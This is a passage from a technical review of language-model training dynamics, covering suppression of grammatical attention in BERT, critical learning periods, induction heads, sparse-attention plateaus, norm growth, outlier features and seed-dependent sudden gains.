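The suppressed model's loss began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, compared with about step 20,000 for the ordinary model. The suppressed model briefly had the lowest loss of the three versions without a release. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned an alternative strategy, which they think relies more on distant words and overall meaning than on local grammar. For example, it might fill in "nests" because "eggs" and "feathers" appear several sentences earlier, without using the verb "builds".

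To test this, they took short segments from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each, and measured the probability the model gave the hidden token. When grammatical attention was suppressed, predictions improved first for the longest segments and then for progressively shorter ones. The ordinary model did not show this pattern, though its checkpoints may have been too far apart to reveal it.

This supports the idea that the suppressed model learned to use longer contexts first. Chen and colleagues also found that the model no longer gave most of its attention to the nearest words, but this is weaker evidence. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty itself pushes attention away from nearby words, whatever strategy the model learns. They also measured the entropy of attention, which is how evenly a head spreads its attention. This measure can't help identify the strategy,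 because their text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether suppression raised or lowered the entropy.

### When to release the penalty

Chen and colleagues trained models with the penalty switched off at different steps. After brief suppression, the structure onset came earlier than in the ordinary model and the jump in UAS was larger. With longer suppression, the jump came later and became smaller, until there was no clear jump. Models where the penalty was switched off after the alternative strategy had formed did not recover the jump, though the damage to their losses and test scores was limited.

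Releasing the penalty while the alternative strategy was forming produced the worst models, with the highest loss and the lowest average GLUE and BLiMP scores. They also did worst in every category of BLiMP pair except ellipsis, which concerns sentences that leave out words the reader can supply. These models had less time to train without the penalty than those released earlier, but that doesn't explain the result, because Chen and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they tested each model exactly 50,000 steps after its release.

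They suggest that a network is fragile during a sudden transition, and that changing the loss then can do damage that later training does not repair. In this case, the release may have removed the pressure to reorganise around distant words when the model had only started to do so, but grammatical attention had already become harder to form. The learning rate alone can't explain the pattern. It was still rising at step 6,000, so a change then had a larger immediate effect than one at step 3,000, but the rate was higher still for the models released after step 10,000, and they suffered less damage. Switching off an unrelated penalty at the same steps would show whether any abrupt change to the loss does similar harm during the transition.

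These results resemble a critical learning period, a stretch of training after which a network can no longer easily learn a feature it has missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the alternative strategy ends such a period for grammatical attention. In an appendix, however, they say their early phases would not count as critical periods, because the models learned the suppressed behaviour as soon as they could. Only the models released from suppression early did so. Both statements fit a critical period that ends at some point after step 3,000, as the alternative strategy forms.

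Suppressing other structures early in training can harm a network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. These neurons normally become common in the first few epochs, and suppressing them from the start reduced accuracy throughout training. Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such neurons are needed only early on. BERT, by contrast, did at least as well without grammatical attention for its first 3,000 steps.

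### Whether grammatical attention is necessary

Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. Read literally, this is too strong, because the suppressed model still chose the right sentence in 62–67% of BLiMP pairs, well above chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to handle some of the grammar. Their results better support the claim that BERT learns considerably less grammar when the penalty is in place.

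The remaining ability might also come from grammatical attention that the penalty did not remove. The model could spread its attention to a related word over many heads, or pass the information through another token. For instance, one layer could copy information about "builds" to the full stop, and a later layer could copy it from there to "nests".

The effect of suppression may also depend on its strength. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied a similar penalty to class-selective neurons in an image classifier at many strengths. Moderate suppression improved test accuracy. Stronger suppression reduced selectivity to about a third of its normal level and left accuracy the same as without the penalty. Beyond that, accuracy fell further as suppression increased. Testing many strengths on BERT could show whether grammar gets worse in proportion to the loss of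 grammatical attention, or only when that attention falls below some minimum.

Chen and colleagues infer that grammatical attention only has to reach a certain level. The promoted model gives this some support, because its BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before its UAS had levelled off. If attention above that level adds nothing, this could also explain why promotion didn't improve the final BLiMP score. The lack of improvement is therefore not evidence that grammatical attention is unnecessary, but it does show that strengthening it is not enough to produce better grammar.

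### Grammar or nearby words

The most serious problem with the experiment is that grammatically related words are often next to each other. Of the four grammatical links in "The bird builds ugly nests", three connect adjacent words: "the" and "bird", "bird" and "builds", and "ugly" and "nests". The penalty therefore covers three of the sentence's four adjacent pairs. The model could easily reduce it by attending less to all nearby words, without using any information about grammar.

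The drop in BLiMP accuracy might then come from losing local attention in general. A model that makes poor use of nearby words would probably struggle with many BLiMP pairs even if grammatical links had no special role. The evidence about the alternative strategy fits this explanation well, because a model that can't easily use nearby words would likely learn from distant ones first.

Chen and colleagues accept that the capabilities onset may be caused by a closely related pattern rather than by grammatical attention. They argue that their penalty is closely targeted, and that the capabilities onset always followed the structure onset when they changed when the structure onset happened. But a penalty that delays grammatical attention probably delays local attention too, so this consistent order doesn't show which of them is the cause.

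A control experiment could do this by penalising attention between words that have no direct grammatical link. For each grammatical link, the experimenter would choose two such words the same distance apart. The example sentence has only one such adjacent pair, "builds" and "ugly", so most of the pairs would have to come from elsewhere in the text. Using the same $\lambda$ would not make the two penalties equal, because the model probably already attends less to unrelated words. The experimenter should set the strength so that both penalties remove the same total amount of attention.

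If BLiMP accuracy fell as much under this control as under the original penalty, the cause would be the loss of local attention. If accuracy stayed near the baseline, the grammatical links themselves would matter. Another useful test would penalise only links between words at least four positions apart, where attention to adjacent words cannot replace attention that follows the grammar.

No one appears to have run either experiment on a masked language model. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) had earlier made a related change in the other direction, adding a loss term that steers the attention heads of masked language models towards simple, predetermined patterns. The models trained faster and did better on downstream tasks. The paper concludes that individual heads don't have to match linguistic relations for a model to do well at language modelling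 or downstream tasks. This agrees with the suppressed BERT's nearly normal GLUE score at step 300,000, but it doesn't show whether a model without such heads can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### Similar experiments on copying

The closest later experiment suppressed induction heads instead of grammatical attention. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier mention and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next. These heads form suddenly, at about the time language models get better at using earlier text. Researchers had therefore suspected that the heads were a foundation for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

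Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters without rewarding it for copying repeated text. They excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. Only one of the model's 128 attention heads ever reached a high score for matching repeated text, compared with 12 in an ordinary model.

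The altered model still learned tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the prompt's examples never contained the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time. The ability therefore doesn't depend on the heads forming suddenly, although the two emerge close together in ordinary training.

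Şahin and colleagues also ran a control of the kind missing for BERT. They trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. It repeated random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, almost as often as the ordinary model (93.7%) and far more often than the model trained without copyable tokens (13.3%). Copying therefore declined because of which tokens they left out, not how many.

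Promoting induction heads had a similar result to promoting grammatical attention. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed sequences of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. With the same amount of computation for every version, the extra sequences made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve in-context learning. When Sabry and Belz removed the most active 2% of these heads in each layer, performance fell most in the models trained only on natural text. The extra activity was apparently more redundant than the activity that developed naturally. Removing the grammatical heads from ordinary BERTs and from those trained to promote grammatical attention would show whether the same is true of grammatical attention.

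### Simplicity bias and competition

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. It becomes a problem when a simple solution works well enough that training only weakly favours a better one. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them gets most of its training pictures right, so learning what a cow looks like would reduce its errors only slightly.

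Chen and colleagues see grammatical attention as a simple solution of this kind. People can interpret it, and the complexity of BERT's representations falls just before it forms. In their view, relying on it too early keeps the model from learning other useful patterns, and briefly suppressing it gives the model a chance to learn them. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that she had seen something similar as a student, when she found that starting with a simple task is "poison when you try to scale up".

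The evidence for this in BERT is limited. Briefly suppressing grammatical attention helped only slightly, and the benefit had disappeared by step 300,000. The model trained to encourage grammatical attention did badly, but its training rewarded more of it than an ordinary model would develop, so its poor performance doesn't show that the ordinary amount is harmful.

The timing is also hard to explain. Under suppression, the alternative strategy appeared at about step 6,000, while grammatical attention normally appears at about step 20,000. If networks learn the simplest useful solution first, the alternative strategy seems to be the simpler one. If grammatical attention normally prevents the alternative strategy from forming at step 6,000, it must do so long before it is detectable in UAS. An early preference for nearby words may prevent the alternative strategy from forming, and the penalty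 may remove this preference along with grammatical attention.

Chen and colleagues compare this competition to the one between dense and sparse subnetworks that Merrill and colleagues described in parity networks. In the parity networks, both groups of neurons were present in the same run, whereas the evidence in BERT comes from comparing separate runs in which the experimenters suppressed one of the two strategies. No one has identified the heads or neurons behind the alternative strategy, so it is unclear whether the two strategies compete for the same parts of the network.

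The two strategies might plausibly compete, because a head that attends more to a related word has less attention left for distant ones. However, BERT has 144 heads and could in principle assign some to each strategy. The outcome also differed from that in the parity networks, where the sparse subnetwork took over from a dense one that had already fitted the training data. In BERT, once the alternative strategy had formed, releasing the penalty did not bring back the sudden rise in grammatical attention.

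## The same patterns in other language models

Most language models since BERT predict the next word instead of filling in hidden ones. Separate studies of these models examine attention structure, growing norms, and sudden gains that don't show in a smooth loss curve. There is good evidence linking attention structure to sudden gains, but very little linking growing norms to them.

### How an induction head completes a repeated sequence

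An induction head, which continues a repeated passage by copying, depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later the word "Mrs" again. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, so the model's list of numbers for "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query that matches any token with "Mrs" before it. It therefore attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict that word next.

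The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses repeated random sequences to find these heads. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output makes that token more likely to be predicted next.

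"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The difference was below 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At that level, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss fell visibly faster. In large models, this window falls within the first 1–2% of training.

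Changes in individual predictions fit this mechanism, even where the predictions got worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at finishing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Moving the jump

Models with a single layer never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved. This is what the circuit predicts, because a key computed in the first layer has no information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues removed the obstacle by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

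$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own share $s$, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than before. The jump in in-context learning shifted along with the formation of induction heads. However, the mixed keys could also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token, so the experiment does not completely single out induction heads.

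Removing heads from trained models gives more direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies the first layer of a two-layer model that had learned to copy labels from its context. Cutting the direct path from that layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the heads contributed through the second layer. Earlier in training, the direct path had helped to reduce the loss.

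Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for large models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints per model, so induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared at different times. They suggest that the models may have learned at that point in training to combine heads from different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

Şahin and colleagues later trained a model to copy very little and found that it still learned other tasks from its prompt. This limits what the heads can explain, but it does not contradict the earlier result, which measured how loss falls over the course of a text rather than how well a model learns such tasks. That fall in loss depends heavily on recurring names and phrases, which copying helps the model predict.

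### Why sparse attention appears suddenly

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain the delay using a task simple enough to analyse. The input is a sequence of $T$ random tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear function of the last token, and the other $T-1$ tokens are irrelevant. The model has to learn which token to attend to and which linear function to apply to it.

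At first it attends equally to all tokens, so the relevant one gets a share of only $1/T$. Let $\alpha$ be this share, $\Delta a$ the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others, and $w$ the model's progress in learning the linear function, which starts at 0 and should reach $\sqrt d$. Leaving out terms that stay small during the plateau, the equations of Zucchet and colleagues become

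$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha\,w}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{e^{\Delta a}}{T}$$

The function is hard to learn while attention is spread out, and attention gets no signal until the model has learned something about the function. Learning either one then speeds up learning the other, much like the weights in the product network that Barak and colleagues analysed. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$, and the growth of $w$ becomes explosive at about $t = 1.25\,T\sqrt d$. The table shows the result for $T = 512$ and $d = 64$.

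| Time, in units of $T\sqrt d$ | Progress $w$ (target 8) | Attention to the relevant token | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 0.86 | 1 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 1.20 | 2 | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 | 3 | 15% | 89% |

Attention to the relevant token reaches seven times its starting value before the loss has fallen by 1%. In simulations, the length of the plateau before the jump was almost exactly proportional to $T\sqrt d$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence and $d$ is the number of values in each token. Quadrupling the number of tokens therefore makes the plateau four times as long, while quadrupling the size of each token only doubles it.

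Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, it starts with $B$ times as much attention, and the plateau is $B$ times shorter. Repeating the same relevant token across many sequences also helps, because the model learns the function for that token early, and attention can then improve for all the other tokens.

A standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam followed the same trends on a harder version of the task, but with different exponents. Its plateau grew as $T^{0.80}d^{1.29}$, so token size now mattered more than the number of tokens. The theory therefore predicts which properties of the data cause delay, but not how much delay they cause in a realistic network.

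Zucchet and colleagues then tested a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. The sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first member of one pair, and the model has to give the second. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the number of pairs therefore made the model take almost five times as long to reach that accuracy, while doubling the vocabulary made it take about 1.7 times as long. They suspect that the number of pairs matters so much because two attention layers have to become sparse together. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result for a minimal task and a modified transformer, where the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

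Repeating a token within the context made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and repeating tokens across sequences made it emerge up to twice as soon. Too much repetition harmed generalisation. For example, when the queried token appears several times in the context, the model can often succeed by choosing the most frequent value, a strategy that fails on sequences without repetition.

If the same process determines when grammatical attention forms in BERT, that attention should form earlier when the model is trained on shorter texts. Zucchet and colleagues did not test this. They point out that networks without attention can improve just as abruptly, so sparse attention cannot explain every sudden gain.

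### Attention as the bottleneck during the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) directly changed a small transformer's attention while it learned. Their main task takes 16 numbers. The first output repeats the first number, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the number at that position and the one before it. For example, the inputs 3, 15 and 4 give 3, 1 and 2. The model trained on new sequences at every step, without weight decay, so neither memorisation nor the slow decay of a memorised solution could cause the delay.

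The progress measure is the share of attention that falls on the inputs needed for each output. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, and ended near 80%. During the plateau, the model already got the first output right, because that only required copying. It tended to fill the other positions with one repeated number, and its internal representations of those positions were nearly identical.

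Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by a constant from a chosen training step onwards. A factor of 10 made the model learn faster, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau. They also put parts of a trained model into new models. The remaining layers learned without a significant plateau when the new model had the trained attention, but the plateau remained when it instead had the trained embeddings or the trained feedforward layer (the part that processes each token separately).

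The equations above partly explain this asymmetry. If attention is correct from the start, the plateau disappears, because the linear function gets its full signal at once. If the function is correct from the start, attention still begins at $1/T$ and takes about $T$ units of time to escape. With 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, this is a tenth as long as the original plateau, but it still grows with sequence length. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough.

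These interventions are better evidence of cause than the timing alone. However, the transplanted attention already contains part of the solution, as it did in Hidajat and colleagues' attention experiments. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn on these tasks.

Some of the results were also checked in larger models, but not the ones about attention. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the representations of different tokens became nearly parallel within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity between token representations was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. A phase of repetitive output therefore occurs in real language models, but these measurements do not show that slow attention learning causes it.

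A BERT model trained on a mathematical task behaved much like the small transformers. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT to fill in hidden entries of a low-rank matrix, whose rows and columns follow a few shared patterns. The loss plateaued, then dropped suddenly. The model went from copying its masked input to predicting the hidden entries accurately, and its attention heads developed patterns relevant to the task.

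### Norm growth in T5

Merrill and colleagues end their parity paper by speculating that selective norm growth might also drive sudden gains in large language models. Neither of the two earlier findings they cite shows a small group of weights growing before such a gain.

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured the total weight norm at 104 checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so it doubled between step 100,000 and step 400,000. The fit was almost perfect, which rules out a sudden acceleration. The norm grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones, but it followed a square-root curve in all of them. In the parity networks, by contrast, a few neurons grew while the rest shrank.

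Weight growth throughout a network can still make attention sparser. If two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. Multiplying both scores by five gives them 99.3% and 0.7%. The T5 study calls a network saturated if making all its weights much larger would hardly change the direction of its internal representations. In small saturated language models, most heads attended either to about one position or evenly to the whole sequence. This links norm growth to sparse attention, but through a gradual change across the whole network.

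### Outlier features

Merrill and colleagues also cite *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which found that storing language models with 8-bit numbers failed for models above a certain size. The cause was a handful of outlier features, positions in the model's internal lists of numbers where the values are up to 20 times as large as elsewhere. These values are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, although Merrill and colleagues describe them as weights of high magnitude.

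In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about 150,000 outliers occurred per text, all in the same six features. Setting these six to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 600–1,000%. Removing six randomly chosen features raised it by about 0.1%. The model's predictions depended on very few features, which makes the comparison with the sparse parity subnetwork tempting.

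The outliers also spread abruptly, from some of the layers in smaller models to all of them at around 6.7 billion parameters. But Dettmers and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so this is not a transition during training. Nor did it come with a visible gain in language modelling:

| Parameters | Perplexity at full precision | Perplexity with simple 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
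| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 |

At full precision, perplexity falls steadily as models grow past the size at which outliers reach every layer. Only the rounded model changes abruptly, because one huge value makes the rounding coarser for the others. An individual ability could still jump at this size without affecting average perplexity, but the experiment did not test for this.

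Later work shows that outliers are common and that models acquire them in training. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds extremely large activations in every model family it examines, including LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), these activations are absent at the start of training, often peak early and then decline. Their development is predictable, as a single formula describes their size over training with an average $R^2$ of 0.984. The shape of the curve differs between shallow, middle and deep layers.

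*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) comes closest to connecting outliers with behaviour over training. In Pythia-12b, a sizeable number of outlier dimensions appeared from step 3,000. From then on, removing them reduced accuracy, though only slightly at first, and they gradually specialised in predicting frequent words. The outliers and their function therefore developed together, but the study describes no sudden gain in ability.

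*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training at very low numerical precision, traces many outliers in an ordinary transformer to the softmax step in attention, where the scores become more extreme as entropy falls. Outliers may therefore be partly a by-product of attention becoming concentrated. None of these studies links outliers to a capability jump, so the speculation about selective growth in large models still has no direct support.

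### Sudden gains beneath a smooth loss

A model can learn skills suddenly even when its overall loss curve is smooth. Suppose four equally large groups of examples each require a different skill, and the loss on each group falls from 3 to 1 as soon as the model learns the skill that group requires.

| Step | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
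| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The average falls by the same amount at every checkpoint, even though each group improves suddenly. With 1,000 groups instead of four, each jump would lower the average by only 0.002, too little to see even with frequent checkpoints.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such groups without deciding in advance which skills to test. They follow the loss on each example separately. Because one example may need several skills, they also divide each change in its loss among different directions in the space of all the weights. If $b$ is one such direction, its share of the change between two checkpoints is approximately

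$$\langle b, \nabla L\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. Suppose the gradient is −2 in one direction and +1 in another, and the weights move by 0.1 in both. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1. The total loss falls by only 0.1, which conceals the larger improvement. The full method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature, and uses the directions in which the loss curves most strongly at successive checkpoints.

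POLCA adds up each direction's contributions over time and groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes. The researchers tested it on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that require carrying a 1. Carries made up 51% of the purest group, compared with 97% using POLCA. About 35% of the POLCA groups had a break after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, but none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

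Both comparisons probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. POLCA groups the examples again for every direction, so it has more chances to produce one very pure group. The researchers date breaks with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, so a late date alone does not prove that a change was sudden. The carrying group is more convincing because it came from one of the two leading directions, contained 90% carries, and had a curve that changed visibly.

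In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions examined had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the labels partly by hand, and they did not remove or suppress anything to test whether a direction was necessary for its skill. The method finds candidates for hidden transitions, and confirming each one would still need an intervention like Chen and colleagues'. It also requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have so far applied it only to small models.

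### Sudden gains that depend on the random seed

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures how often transitions like these recur when training is repeated. It does this for several tasks by training between 80 and 250 models per setting that differ only in their random seed. The seed determines a model's starting weights and, in most experiments, the order of its data.

One task is to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that can sing does move". The correct question is "Does my unicorn that can sing move?", but the simpler rule would move "can". Most three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%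 because they always moved the first auxiliary.

When results form two clusters, a gradual change can look sudden. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% between two model sizes, the most common result jumps from failure to success. Someone who trains one model of each size may see a jump, a smooth curve or a decline, depending on the random seeds. The clusters persisted under a continuous measure, as they did in the same study's addition experiment.

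Models tested on multiple-choice questions also split into two clusters by accuracy. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and trained 80 versions on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. One cluster stayed near 0% accuracy because the models did not answer in the required format, while the other reached at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 did at least about as well as guessing. The training losses did not cluster, so they could not be used to identify which models had failed.

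These jumps occur between model sizes or data mixtures, not between steps of one training run. They still matter for the evidence on parity and BERT, which comes from five and three runs respectively. If all five runs show a pattern, up to 45% of possible runs could lack it, and the chance of seeing it in all five would still be above the usual 5% threshold. For three runs, the figure is 63%. The experiments show that the reported sequence can happen, but give little information about how often it does.

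Averages over a few runs are also ambiguous. The models in which Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention throughout training had an average BLiMP accuracy of 62% after 300,000 steps. Three models with similar accuracy could produce this average, but so could two models at 68% and one at chance. The first case would suggest that suppression reliably weakens grammar, while the second would suggest that it makes complete failure more likely.

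Comparing many runs does not always reveal such splits. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty training runs of Pythia models of several sizes and finds that, apart from a few outliers, they follow consistent paths. Their learning phases also resemble those of models like BERT and occur at the same time in training. However, the study tracks overall performance and general properties of the representations, which can remain stable while a particular rule varies, as the training loss did for Qwen.

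Obtaining 80 runs by resetting the last layers of a finished model takes little compute, but this method would not work for grammatical attention in BERT, which forms early in training and across many layers. Testing how reliably this attention precedes grammatical ability would require training dozens of new models, although each would need only about 50,000 of the planned million steps.
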